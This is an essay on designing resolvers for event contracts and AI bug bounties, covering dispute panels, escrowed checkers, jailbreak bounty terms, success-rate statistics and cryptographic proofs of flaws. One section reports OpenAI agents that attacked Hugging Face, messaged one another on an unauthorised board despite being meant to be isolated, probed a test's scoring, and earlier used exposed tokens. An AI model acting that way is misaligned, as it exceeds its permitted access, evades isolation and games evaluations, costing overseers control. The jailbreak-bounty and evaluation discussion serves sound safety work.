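Reform has been slow. In a consultation published in September 2024, market participants broadly supported a separate governance body, fuller publication of decisions and up to three independent members, according to BCG Expand's *ISDA Publishes Results of DC Review Consultation* (2024). The governance body was formed in July 2025 and now controls the rules. But its resolutions of 7 July (Credit Derivatives Governance Committee, 2026) list representatives of at least eight of the 11 firms that vote on credit events. In June 2026 ISDA announced that S&P Global Market Intelligence would administer the committees. ISDA also said that a move towards decision-makers from outside the market had been agreed, but gave no date.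 The 11 voting members that took their seats in April 2026 were all banks or funds.

Under Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), a committee would try to publish the key factors behind each decision, especially on novel issues. It would leave out dissenting views unless the voting members unanimously agreed to include them. The public could comment on the proposal until 30 May 2026.

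The committees are a useful example of how to allocate seats, hold votes and set deadlines, but they show very little about how to handle secret evidence. Anyone who submits information must confirm that it can be made public, and outside reviewers may consider only what was available to the committee when it voted. A panel judging AI intrusions would often need records that the developer has never published.

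### Grading the damage from a cyber attack

The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body founded by the insurance industry, started work in February 2025. A committee of specialists, chaired by the former head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre, grades major attacks from one to five, based on their total cost to the UK and how many organisations they affect. The centre concentrates on attacks that may cost more than £100 million and harm several organisations.

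| | Marks & Spencer and the Co-op | Jaguar Land Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | April 2025 | Around 1 September 2025 |
| Ruling | 20 June 2025 | 22 October 2025 |
| Grade | 2 | 3 |
| Estimated cost | £270 million to £440 million | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion |
| Organisations affected | Two retailers, with effects on their suppliers and partners | More than 5,000, mostly through the carmaker's supply chain and dealers |

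The centre treated the attacks on the two retailers as a single event because one group claimed both, they happened close together and the methods were similar. It left out an attack on the department store Harrods because it had too little information. Such choices can determine whether a contract pays out. If two related attacks cost £200 million each, a contract with a £300 million threshold pays out only if the resolver counts them as one.

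Cost estimates are also imprecise. If a contract had paid out when the retailers' losses exceeded £350 million, the centre could not have said with confidence two months after the attack whether they had, because £350 million was near the middle of its estimated range.

An event contract with a damage threshold could sensibly use such a body, but the sample contract depends on a different question. The centre can estimate lost car production without reading server logs, and its grade does not depend on who carried out the attack or whether an AI agent was involved.

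### What a court does with words that do not fit

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The American drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. The US government had blamed Russia's military for the malware.

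A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion required some kind of military action and did not cover an attack that came through commercial accounting software, whether or not a government was behind it. Several insurers had settled by then, leaving about $700 million in dispute. The others settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

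Courts read exclusions in insurance policies narrowly, partly because the insurer usually writes them. This principle helped Merck, but it would not help the sample contract's buyers. Neither side of an exchange contract writes the terms, so a panel has no reason to read unclear words against the sellers. It needs its own rule, such as choosing the meaning an informed trader would have expected when the contract was listed.

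The case also took six and a half years. Over that time, the sample contract's $1 million pot would forgo about $260,000 in interest at 4% a year, or 26 cents a contract, which is more than the buyers paid for each one.

### The investigations of the Hugging Face attack

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI models that may misbehave, published reports on the July attack. OpenAI had run the agents and held the fullest records. It also set the terms for METR and Redwood's work, which limited them to the week from 7 to 13 July. METR examined how the agents acted, reasoned and worked together.

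According to Fortune, the reports described about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) added that agents supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Nobody disputed that the agents were OpenAI's. On those facts, a panel could have settled a contract on the July attack as Yes without much difficulty.

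The agents' purpose was harder to establish. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The rewritten sample contract does not depend on motive, so the panel would not have to infer it.

The outside investigators could not check OpenAI's account of how its agents had used exposed tokens in May, because that episode fell outside the week they investigated. If OpenAI had not disclosed it, the resolver would have learned nothing about it from two honest and competent outside reports.

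Investigators who depend on a developer for records also have trouble telling whether those records are complete. This is true of any invited investigation, so it isn't a reason to suspect this one. A panel can reduce the problem by setting its own dates, asking for a list of all the systems that keep relevant logs, and comparing the developer's records with the victim's.

### A panel for the sample contract

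The design below borrows the committees' fixed deadlines and outside reviewers but keeps traders off the panel.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Pool | The exchange names 15 people before trading begins. Each serves one term and cannot be reappointed. |
| Selection | After a dispute, the exchange draws five by lot: three who investigate computer intrusions, one who tests AI agents and one lawyer. |
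| Pay | Each member gets the same fixed fee from escrow, whatever the ruling and however long the case takes. |
| Recusal | A member steps down if they or a close relative hold the contract, or have had a job, shares, fees or research money from the developer, the victim or a rival developer within three years. A reserve takes the seat. |
| Logs | Members read them in a secure room, under a duty of confidentiality and a ban on trading. |
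| Deadline | The panel rules within 60 days. Four members can extend this once, by 30 days. |
| Reasons | The panel publishes its finding on each disputed fact, the vote and any dissent, but leaves out secret details. |
| Appeal | Holders of 5% of the contracts can appeal within 14 days if a member hid a conflict or the panel misread the terms or ignored evidence. Three new reviewers decide. |

One of the rewritten terms would have to change because it requires evidence to be public by 30 September 2027, which would stop the panel from relying on anything it read in a secure room. The term should instead require a specific public accusation by that date, backed by the victim or by two separate news reports, and let the panel check the accusation against confidential records. Waiting sixty more days would cost about $6,600 in interest on the $1 million pot, or two-thirds of a cent per contract.

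The panel itself costs much more. If each member charges $12,000, a case costs $60,000, or 6 cents on a contract that sold for 20 cents. If one contract in ten goes to a panel, an exchange could cover the fees by charging 0.6 cents on every contract. Making whoever raises the dispute pay would be cheaper for everyone else, but it would shut out small holders with good evidence.

Access to logs is the weakest part of the design, because neither the panel nor the exchange can force a developer to hand them over. The exchange could refuse to list contracts on developers that have not signed an access agreement, but developers could then prevent a market by not signing. Without an agreement, the panel must rely on the victim's logs and public evidence. It could also treat a developer's refusal to share logs as evidence for Yes, but should give this only modest weight, since the developer may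 have customers' privacy to protect and the sellers would lose money because of a refusal they could not control.

### What one conflicted member can do

Suppose each honest member of the five-person panel is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A member with a conflict of interest always votes for the wrong answer because that answer pays him. The table compares a simple majority with two versions of the four-fifths rule. In one, the contract settles as No unless four members vote Yes. In the other, either answer needs four votes, and a deadlock goes to three outside reviewers who are also right 80% of the time.

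| Chance that the contract settles as Yes | Simple majority | Four-fifths, otherwise No | Four-fifths, otherwise outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened; all five are honest | 94% | 74% | 97% |
| The event happened; one member always votes No | 82% | 41% | 91% |
| It did not happen; all five are honest | 6% | 0.7% | 3% |
| It did not happen; one member always votes Yes | 18% | 3% | 9% |

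Requiring a four-fifths vote for Yes, with No as the default, protects sellers very well against a bought Yes. But if the event happened, one member on the sellers' side cuts the buyers' chance of payment from 74% to 41%, because a mistake by just one honest member is then enough to block a Yes. The buyers' average loss is about $330,000 on one million contracts. This rule suits the sample contract badly because a wrong Yes and a wrong No cost the same.

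Sending deadlocks to outside reviewers does better than a simple majority in every row. The conflicted member can still cause delay by raising the chance of a deadlock from 26% to 56%. The real benefit would be smaller than in the table, since panel members and reviewers who read the same incomplete logs may make the same mistake.

### Expertise against independence

The recusal rule would exclude many of the people who know most about AI agents. Staff of the security firm Irregular, for example, could not judge a contract on any of the four developers whose models the firm has tested. METR and similar groups need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, so they have something to lose even if they take no money from developers. Former employees may hold shares in the developer or a grudge against it.

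A less expert panel may still be the better choice if its members are independent. If five independent members are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right in 84% of cases. If five specialists are each right 80% of the time, but one has a conflict of interest and always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right in 82% of cases. With two such members, it is right in only 51%. In this example, avoiding one conflicted member helps slightly more than raising every member's accuracy by ten points. This would change if the less expert members could not follow the evidence at all, because a panel that guesses is right only half the time.

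The shortage is also less severe because people who investigate intrusions at banks, telephone companies and government agencies routinely determine whether someone guessed a password, used a stolen one or had permission. Specialist knowledge of AI matters mainly for deciding whether an agent did it and whose agent it was, so the design reserves only one seat for someone who tests agents. If every suitable candidate for that seat has ties to a developer, the exchange should fill it with another intrusion investigator. It should let the AI specialists give written evidence, with their ties disclosed and no vote, much as clearing houses advise the credit committees.

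## Checking a confidential report and ruling on the bounty

A bounty claim is easier to judge than an intrusion, because a checker can usually run the test again and see whether the system fails, while a panel ruling on an intrusion must reconstruct a past event from other people's records. But the finder must first hand over the report, and fears that the buyer will read it, repair the flaw and refuse to pay. The buyer won't pay for a claim it hasn't seen. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962 for information of every kind. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

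Most bounty programmes resolve this in the buyer's favour by making researchers disclose the flaw first, as Tech.eu's *The bug-bounty court bringing order to DeFi* (2025) notes. The main restraint on the buyer is its reputation. Suppose the buyer can save $50,000 by refusing a valid claim, but would lose future reports worth $200,000 if other researchers heard about the refusal. Refusing then pays if the chance of them hearing is below one in four. A confidentiality agreement that stops the finder from complaining lowers that chance.

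### From report to payment

An independent checker can stand between the two sides. For an invented $50,000 bounty on an AI model, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The buyer publishes its criteria, including the system, the kind of flaw, the number of tries and the grading rule.
2. It places the $50,000 in escrow, together with the checker's fee.
3. The finder sends the checker a dated report.
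4. The checker reproduces the flaw on the version of the system that the finder tested.
5. Within 14 days, the checker issues a short ruling on each criterion.
6. If the report qualifies, the escrow agent pays the finder without asking for the buyer's permission.
7. The buyer receives the full report and repairs the flaw, and the checker tests the repair.
8. On a date fixed in the ruling, the finder may publish, leaving out anything that would still help an attacker.

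Escrow protects the finder more than secrecy does. Once the buyer has put the money in escrow, the checker can report an urgent flaw the same day without weakening the finder's claim to it.

Buyers need protection too, mainly from worthless reports. A $100 deposit, which the checker refunds for any serious report, would discourage most of them. Someone who submits machine-written reports, each with a 0.1% chance of winning a $50,000 bounty, would win an average of $50 per report and lose more than that in deposits. An honest finder who is 80% sure of a refund has an expected loss of $20 on the deposit.

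Only the developer can supply an old version of a model that runs on its own servers, so the terms should require it to keep that version available until the ruling, along with the filters that screen the model's input and output. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that standard report forms would make AI flaws easier to submit, reproduce and sort. It also calls for legal protection for researchers and shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone a flaw may affect. A flaw in one company's model may also exist in a rival's, so allowing the checker to speak only to the buyer could leave the rival's users exposed.

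### Who could do the checking

| Checker | What it can see | Who pays it | If it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty platform | The report, the buyer's replies and earlier reports to the same programme | The buyer | Buyers and finders may leave |
| National coordination centre | The report and whatever the vendor shares in confidence | Taxpayers, at least in part | Vendors may stop sharing information |
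| Government AI institute | The report and any models that developers agree to share | Taxpayers | Developers may withdraw access |
| Independent evaluator | The report and whatever access the developer grants | Donors, clients or the bounty's escrow | The developer may end access, and a small group may be unable to compensate anyone |

Bounty platforms have the most practice, but their own staff can steal reports. In 2022 HackerOne said that an employee had copied customers' vulnerability reports and tried to resell them. The Stack (2022) reports that he had access from 4 April to 23 June, contacted seven customers, and called the accusations baseless. PortSwigger's *HackerOne employee stole data from bug bounty reports for financial gain* says that a customer raised the alarm after receiving reports of the same flaw from two sources. A criminal who bought a stolen report to exploit the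 flaw would have had no reason to complain.

Vendors don't pay CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that gets part of its funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It doesn't pay finders either, and its HackerOne page, which FireBounty reposted, offered them only acknowledgement and "a sense of altruism". CERT/CC tries to verify each report, so it could confirm a flaw for a bounty that someone else had funded, if it agreed to take on that work. However, its *An Overview of the Coordination Process* warns that it may decline valid reports that are minor or that it lacks the staff to handle.

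Disclosure deadlines suit ordinary software better than AI models. CERT/CC generally aims to publish details 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, though it will negotiate. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, may publish after 45 days if the vendor does not respond, even if there is no fix. The threat of publication discourages vendors from ignoring reports, but a dangerous flaw in an AI model may still be unfixed when the 45 days end.

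A finder may also worry that a government will keep the flaw secret for its own spies to use. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* offers some reassurance, because reports made under it do not go to the interagency body that weighs whether to disclose flaws or keep them secret. A government AI institute would need to make a similar promise. Such institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute, already test some models before release and have experience with dangerous material. But they depend on developers' cooperation, and they would be new to ruling on outsiders' bounties.

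Independent evaluators such as METR know how to measure a model's behaviour, but they depend on developers in the same way. Splitting the work among these bodies would reduce the damage any one of them could do. A platform could keep the records, a bank could hold the money, and an evaluator could hold the one copy of the report it needs for its tests. The terms should still entitle the finder to payment if the report leaks after she submits it, no matter who holds it.

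### HackerOne's mediation

HackerOne lets a finder request mediation if, for example, a firm pays less than its published minimum or removes a system from its scope after receiving a report. According to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, only finders with a positive "signal", a score based on their earlier reports, can request it, and only for reports closed within the past three months. HackerOne first asks the firm to try to resolve the dispute within three business days. If that fails, HackerOne's staff review the evidence and decide how hard to press the firm.

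HackerOne's mediators have a technical background and can have the platform's assessment of a report corrected. According to HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations*, they can only ask the customer questions and make recommendations. Some customers send complaints back to the platform. GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)*, for example, tells finders that the company can't provide second reviews and points them to mediation. A finder can therefore go back and forth between the two, because HackerOne can't order a buyer to pay even when the buyer defers to it.

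In 2022 HackerOne's chief hacking officer, Chris Evans, said that hackers had won 74% of valid mediation requests that year and the year before. TechTarget's *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes* quotes Tommy DeVoss, who had earned more than $2 million on the platform, as saying that mediation "almost never solves anything". They may both be right, because HackerOne decides which requests are valid. If 300 out of 1,000 requests were valid, a 74% success rate would mean that only 222 of the 1,000 succeeded.

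HackerOne also has a fund for finders whose reports it believes were mishandled, and it decides who gets the money. When TechTarget's article appeared, the fund had paid out $38,650 that year, less than a single top reward in OpenAI's current biology programme. These complaints are now four years old, and HackerOne said at the time that it was hiring more mediators.

### Immunefi's arbitration and vaults

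Immunefi, a bounty platform for blockchain software, offers a stronger remedy, which begins with non-binding mediation. According to Immunefi's *Mediation*, the firm owes a reward only if it decides to repair the flaw. If it rejects Immunefi's recommendation but still repairs the flaw, the finder may publish. These rules would suit AI badly because a developer might accept that a flaw is real but be unable to repair it. An AI bounty should pay for demonstrating a flaw, whether or not the developer repairs it.

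If mediation fails, either side can go to the London Chamber of Arbitration and Mediation (LCAM), if the firm has signed up. Immunefi said at the launch that dozens of firms had. A version of LCAM's *Blockchain Expedited Arbitration Rules* with the start date left blank describes the procedure. One arbitrator decides from documents, normally within four months. The claimant may submit up to 3,000 words of argument and 100 pages of evidence, and can withhold her name from the other side. The parties can't challenge the award in court merely because the arbitrator misunderstood the bug.

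The arbitrator can appoint a technical expert, but only if the claimant agrees and pays. Anyone can copy and test public blockchain code, but to test a hosted AI model the expert would need access to the developer's system, which could be a serious obstacle. The arbitrator can order a party to produce specific documents and draw conclusions from a refusal, but documents may not be enough to reproduce a model's behaviour.

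The fee also puts arbitration out of reach for small bounties. It starts at £7,500 for claims up to £1 million. The loser normally pays both sides' costs. Suppose the firm's costs are £10,000, the finder has no other expenses, and she recovers her fee if she wins. With a bounty of *B* pounds and a chance *q* of winning, she should bring the claim only if

*q* > 17,500 / (*B* + 17,500).

A claimant needs a 78% chance of winning to justify pursuing a £5,000 bounty, 41% for £25,000 and 5% for £350,000. A high fee deters frivolous claims, as Immunefi says, but it also deters good claims for modest sums, and most AI bounties are modest. LCAM has provided a limited number of credits towards the cost.

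Immunefi's vaults hold a firm's bounty money on a blockchain, but they protect the finder less than the escrow in the procedure above. According to Clifford Chance's *LCAM launches Blockchain Expedited Arbitration Rules* (2025), the firm "or, possibly, an arbitrator" can release the money. In Immunefi's own account, the firm starts the transfer after it loses. If the vault holds too little, the firm must add money, and if it doesn't, the finder has to enforce the award elsewhere. The New York Convention, a treaty on arbitration, makes that possible in 172 countries, but she still has to find the firm's assets. She would not have to search for them if the vault paid on the arbitrator's instruction alone.

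### Five common disputes

**Scope.** On 28 April 2026 V12, a security startup, told THORChain, a blockchain trading service, about a bug that it said could drain users' funds. The Defiant's *V12 Says THORChain Silently Patched Its Critical Bug* reports that a contact replied that he knew of no bounty. A spokesperson later said that THORChain had already closed its bounty programme because of the volume of AI-generated reports, though parts of its documentation still mentioned a reward. V12 published the messages, so they show one side of the exchange. Public escrow would have prevented the confusion, because V12 could have checked that the money was there before sending its report. To stop a buyer from narrowing the scope afterwards, the checker should keep a dated copy of the terms and apply the version in force when the report arrived.

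**Duplicates.** Programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, and the second has to trust the buyer's claim that someone else reported it earlier. A checker who receives every report can compare the dates. With AI models, it is often unclear whether two reports describe the same flaw, since very different prompts may exploit one weakness. A practical test is to repair the first flaw and rerun the second finder's prompt. If the prompt still works, the second finder has found a new flaw.

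A developer may say that its own staff found the flaw months ago. Before the programme opens, it can make such claims checkable by giving the checker a dated list of known flaws or by publishing a commitment to the list. Any flaw missing from the list counts as new. If there is no list, the finder should win the dispute, because the developer could easily have kept one.

**Severity.** A researcher known as al_f4lc0n reported a bug in the Injective blockchain and estimated that it put $500 million at risk. In Protos' *Whitehat hacker accuses Injective of ghosting after $500M bug disclosure*, the researcher says Injective fixed the bug, went silent for three months and then offered $50,000. Injective had not responded when the article appeared. Immunefi's *Injective* (2025) listing gave a maximum bounty of $500,000. The page had labels for triage, proof of concept and identity checks, but none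 for arbitration.

A published scale would leave less to argue about. Anthropic has drafted one for jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) in the field of cyber attacks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The total gives a rating from 0 to 4, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. Anthropic wrote the draft to help developers and governments discuss risks, and using it unchanged for a bounty would have two odd effects. A jailbreak would score lower on discoverability if its finder told nobody else than if she published it, and its score for added capability would fall if better tools came out while the checker was still working. Bounty terms should therefore leave out discoverability and rate the jailbreak as of the day the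 report arrived.

**Silent repair.** Patrick Martin told TechTarget that he had reported exposed login details to BMW's programme on HackerOne and waited ten months for a response or reward, although someone had quietly fixed the problem. If the checker can still test the old version, the evidence remains available after a repair.

A repair may also be less complete than it looks. V12 accused THORChain of silently patching a bug that V12 had reported. THORChain's developers wrote a fix for a bug like it on 6 May, but the fix failed automated tests and never reached the computers that run the network. On 15 May a thief took an estimated $10.7 million through what outside researchers called the same kind of flaw. THORChain says V12's bug had nothing to do with the theft. If a checker had tested the repair, users would at least have had an independent account of whether it worked.

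The two sides can still disagree about when to publish a bug after the bounty is paid. Two researchers reported a serious bug in btcd, a program for running part of the Bitcoin network, and got a fix and a bounty. They had agreed with btcd's maintainer to publish on 23 September 2024, but in *Non-disclosure of a consensus bug in btcd* (2024) they complain that he repeatedly asked for a delay as the date approached. A publication date in the checker's ruling would bind both sides, with an extension only if the checker finds that users are still in danger.

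### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

OpenAI runs a public safety programme and a private one for biology. Anthropic's programme also focuses on biology. Both companies' biology programmes reward universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions instead of just one. The terms in the table come from OpenAI (2026), published in March, OpenAI (2026), published in July, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). The maximum reward for OpenAI's public programme comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which relays a press report.

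| | OpenAI, public safety programme | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns payment | Hijacking an agent at least 50% of the time; other plausible and material harm by an agent; leaks of company secrets; ways round account controls | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biosafety questions | A new universal jailbreak that yields detailed answers to harmful biological questions |
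| Top reward | $7,500 | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Who judges | OpenAI's bounty teams | OpenAI, which may also reward partial success | Anthropic, using an internal rubric |
| Secrecy | The announcement mentions no confidentiality agreement | Participants sign a confidentiality agreement | Participants may not reveal jailbreaks, even repaired ones, or the questions, safeguards and models |

Maximum rewards for biology bounties have risen. Anthropic's went from $15,000 to $25,000 and then $35,000 over successive programmes, and OpenAI doubled its own from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. In each programme, the company that would have to pay still decides whether it owes the money, and Anthropic reserves that decision to its "sole criteria and discretion". None of the three announcements mentions escrow or an outside appeal. Anthropic's programme runs on HackerOne, so a participant may be able to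 ask for mediation there.

OpenAI's biology terms come closest to a test that an outsider could apply. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The earlier *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions and offered a separate $10,000 prize for a team that needed several prompts. Anthropic's sliding scale, based on how detailed and accurate the answers are, probably measures danger better, but it leaves more room for disagreement because finders can't see the rubric.

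Anthropic gives participants free access to a version that reflects its latest model and filters. This keeps the testing relevant, but the model or filters can change between a finder's report on Monday and the company's check on Friday. If the jailbreak has stopped working by then, the finder needs a record of exactly what she tested.

There is a good case for secrecy about biological weapons, but Anthropic's agreement also covers flaws it has already repaired and "any other information related to the Program", except the programme's existence and the finder's own part in it. Read literally, this would stop a finder from saying publicly that Anthropic had refused to pay her. According to CPO Magazine, cybersecurity agencies issued guidance in 2026 that recommends avoiding such blanket restrictions. The guidance concerns software, where publishing a repaired flaw is usually safe. For AI,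 a narrower agreement could protect the method and the questions and still let the finder describe how the company had treated her.

### Nine successes in fifty tries

AI models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a checker has to measure how frequently a flaw appears. Suppose a finder claims her method works 40% of the time, but the checker tries it 50 times and counts 9 successes, or 18%.

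The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than 18%. A standard 95% interval runs from 8.6%, the lowest rate at which 9 or more successes would still occur 2.5% of the time, to 31.4%, the highest rate at which 9 or fewer would. The claimed 40% is well above this range. If the method worked 40% of the time under the checker's conditions, the checker would see 9 or fewer successes in only about one in 1,300 such tests.

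This does not show that the finder lied. The developer may have changed a filter since she ran her tests, or she and the checker may have counted differently. Suppose 9 of the 50 replies were complete, 12 were useful but left something out, and 29 were refusals. The success rate is 18% if only complete answers count, but 42% if partial answers count too, and then her claim looks accurate. The definition of an attempt matters as much. If a method works 18% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 45% of the time. A finder who made three attempts at each question and counted any success would honestly report a figure above 40%.

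The checker could not have ruled out many success rates with fewer tries. Two successes in 10 tries give an interval from 2.5% to 55.6%, which includes both 18% and 40%. With 36 successes in 200, the interval narrows to about 13% to 24%.

OpenAI pays a bounty for a hijacking only if it works at least half the time, but the announcement doesn't specify the number of tries. The table shows how often a finder would pass if the checker required success in at least half the tries.

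| True success rate | 2 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, so she should fail | 64% | 37% | 10% |
| 50%, exactly at the threshold | 75% | 62% | 56% |
| 60%, so she should pass | 84% | 83% | 94% |

A buyer or finder who could choose the number of tries after reading the report would pick the number that favored their side. Repeated tests cause the same problem. If a finder with a 40% success rate may demand three rounds of 10 tries and keep the best, her chance of passing rises from 37% to 75%. The terms should therefore fix a single number of tries in advance and count every try, including those that time out.

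The tries should also be independent. Fifty tries at one question show little about how the method works on others, so a contract on universal jailbreaks should spread the tries over many questions. A test that requires several successes in a row needs its own rule. If a prompt gets the model to answer each of five questions 80% of the time, independently, it has a 33% chance of getting all five answered in one run, but an 86% chance of doing so at least once in five runs.

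For a $50,000 bounty, the simplest fair rule is a count, such as at least 25 successes in 50 tries on a named version with fixed settings. A rule based on statistical intervals would be harder to apply, and both sides could dispute the method. Two graders who don't know what the finder claimed should mark the replies against published examples of success and failure, which can come from a harmless subject. A third grader should decide any reply they disagree on.

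### Settling an event contract on a secret finding

The same checker could settle an event contract. Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if, by 30 June 2027, a named checker confirms a universal jailbreak in a named developer's model. The outcome should depend on the checker's finding, not on whether the developer pays a bounty, because the developer could delay or refuse payment to prevent a Yes outcome.

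The checker would publish a short certificate with the model's version, the test date, the threshold and the answer, but leave out the prompt, the replies and the test questions. For the sample contract, the checker could use the certificate to confirm each rewritten term without naming the server the agent entered or explaining how it got in.

Attackers learn from even a bare Yes that a flaw exists. They learn little more if the contract covers a whole model, but if it covers one filter against one kind of request, they learn where to look. Drafters should therefore keep the event broad, and the checker should wait to publish until the developer has had time to repair the flaw. Under LCAM's rules, which are a useful precedent, each side gets seven days to comment on a draft of the public version, which must leave out anything that would create a cybersecurity risk.

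The ban on trading by insiders should also cover the finder, who may learn the result before traders do. Halting trading when a report arrives would reveal that someone had found something. The checker can avoid this by publishing on fixed dates, such as the first Monday of each month, whether or not there is anything to announce.

Traders must then trust that the secret questions were reasonable, that the developer supplied the right version, and that the checker graded the replies correctly. They also can't tell whether the checker has quietly set aside a valid report, because a missing certificate could also mean that there were no flaws.

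Some of this affects the price. Assume a 20% chance that someone submits a valid report before the deadline. The checker certifies a valid report 90% of the time, and if there is none, it mistakenly certifies something 5% of the time. The chance of a Yes is

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22,

so the contract is worth 22 cents, and a Yes is correct 82% of the time. If the contract requires a second checker with the same error rates to reach the same result independently, a Yes is correct 99% of the time. But the two checkers would both certify a valid report only 81% of the time, so buyers would lose more often when they should win. A better rule would call in the second checker after any first ruling that a trader or finder disputes, and send a split to a third.

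An exchange could pay an auditor to re-examine a random tenth of the reports each year, including those the checker rejected, and to publish the number of errors. If a checker had wrongly rejected 5 of 100 reports, an audit of 10 chosen at random would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one of those errors. The checker could also release more of the evidence once a repair has held for a year. Neither measure would repay traders who had already lost money to an error, unless the exchange had kept some of its fees in reserve.

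## Proving a flaw exists without revealing it

A checker who rules on a confidential report learns the finder's secret, and traders have to trust the checker's ruling. Cryptography and special hardware can replace part of that trust. The simplest method proves only that the finder had her report by a certain date, while the most powerful can prove that her attack works without showing it to anyone.

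### Dating a report with a commitment

A hash function turns any file into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. A finder can use this to date her report:

1. She writes the report and puts her name in it.
2. She adds a long random number to the file.
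3. She hashes the file and publishes the code, which is her commitment.
4. If a dispute arises, she gives the checker the file. He hashes it and compares the result with the published code.

Without the random number, an outsider could guess the report and test each guess against the code. Suppose reports follow a standard form that names one of 1,000 attack techniques, one of 100 model versions and one of 50 kinds of harm. That makes 5 million possible reports, which a laptop can hash in seconds. Including a secret random 256-bit number in the file makes guessing infeasible. The file also needs her name, because otherwise a rival could republish her code and claim the report as his own once she revealed it.

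A commitment is not evidence that the report is true. A finder could also commit to 100 different guesses and open only the one that turned out to be right. A programme that uses commitments to decide who was first should therefore number each finder's commitments and make her open all of them.

Developers can use the same method. If the developer in the sample contract published a commitment to its agents' logs every night, it could not delete a February intrusion in March without the altered log failing to match the commitment. But it could still omit the intrusion when first recording the log.

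### Running the test inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot alter. Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues explain in *Confidential Computing Proofs* how to use this feature to produce proofs. For a bounty, the finder and the buyer would first agree on a test program. The processor hashes the program and runs it on the finder's secret attack. If the attack works, the processor signs a statement containing the program's hash and the test result. The buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against the program he reviewed.

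This adds little overhead. According to Russinovich and colleagues, recent hardware adds less than 10% to a program's running time. Signed statements from two common types of processor take up about 640 and 2,355 bytes, and a laptop can check either in under 30 milliseconds.

The buyer must trust the processor's design, manufacture and supply chain, its internal software, and whoever has physical access to it. The buyer must also trust the test program, having never seen it run. The processor may also sign a false result by accident, for example if overheating flips a bit at the wrong moment.

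Tramèr and colleagues designed *Sealed-Glass Proofs* to work even if whoever runs the machine can watch everything inside the sealed area, as if its walls were glass, as long as they cannot change it. That is enough for an ordinary software bounty, because the finder runs the machine and already knows her own secret. The buyer still has to trust the manufacturer's signing keys and the processor's resistance to tampering.

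### Turning a program into equations

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone knows a secret input with a stated property, without revealing anything else about that input or depending on a hardware manufacturer. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers and publishes the total, 5. The proof shows that the program ran correctly, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

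To prove that a program has a flaw, the finder turns the program into a set of equations. Some check that each step of the run follows from the one before, others check that every read from memory returns the last value the program wrote there, and the rest check that the program reached a forbidden state, such as writing outside its reserved memory. The input that triggers the flaw and all the intermediate values together solve these equations. The finder proves that she has a solution without revealing it.

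Two projects, both with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, tried this on known flaws. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) worked from the source code of ordinary software. In *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023) worked from compiled programs for the MSP430, a small chip found in embedded devices. Their test programs came from a hacking game in which players break into an electronic lock, so the forbidden state was an "unlock" command.

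| Program | Flaw | Steps in the run | Proving time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | Writes outside reserved memory | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | Writes outside reserved memory | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, encryption software | Leaks another user's password | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |
| Lock exercise "New Orleans" | Password stored in the program | 2,392 | 22 s | 295 MB |
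| Lock exercise "Vladivostok" | Bypasses a memory defence | 50,823 | 7 min 34 s | 6 GB |

The sizes are not fully comparable because the lock figures measure the finished proof, while the others measure the resources used in a live exchange between prover and verifier. Cuéllar and colleagues describe the 460 GB as memory in one place and as communication in another.

The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, discovered in 2014. An attacker could send a short message, claim that it was long, and receive whatever was stored next to it in the server's memory. The proof covered about 10 steps of the program per second, while an ordinary processor runs billions. At that speed, the proof took a day and a half, which is acceptable for a serious bug.

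In the *Cheesecloth* tests, the prover and verifier exchanged messages, and a proof of this kind convinces only the verifier who takes part. Green and colleagues produced a proof file that anyone can check, which suits an event contract with thousands of traders.

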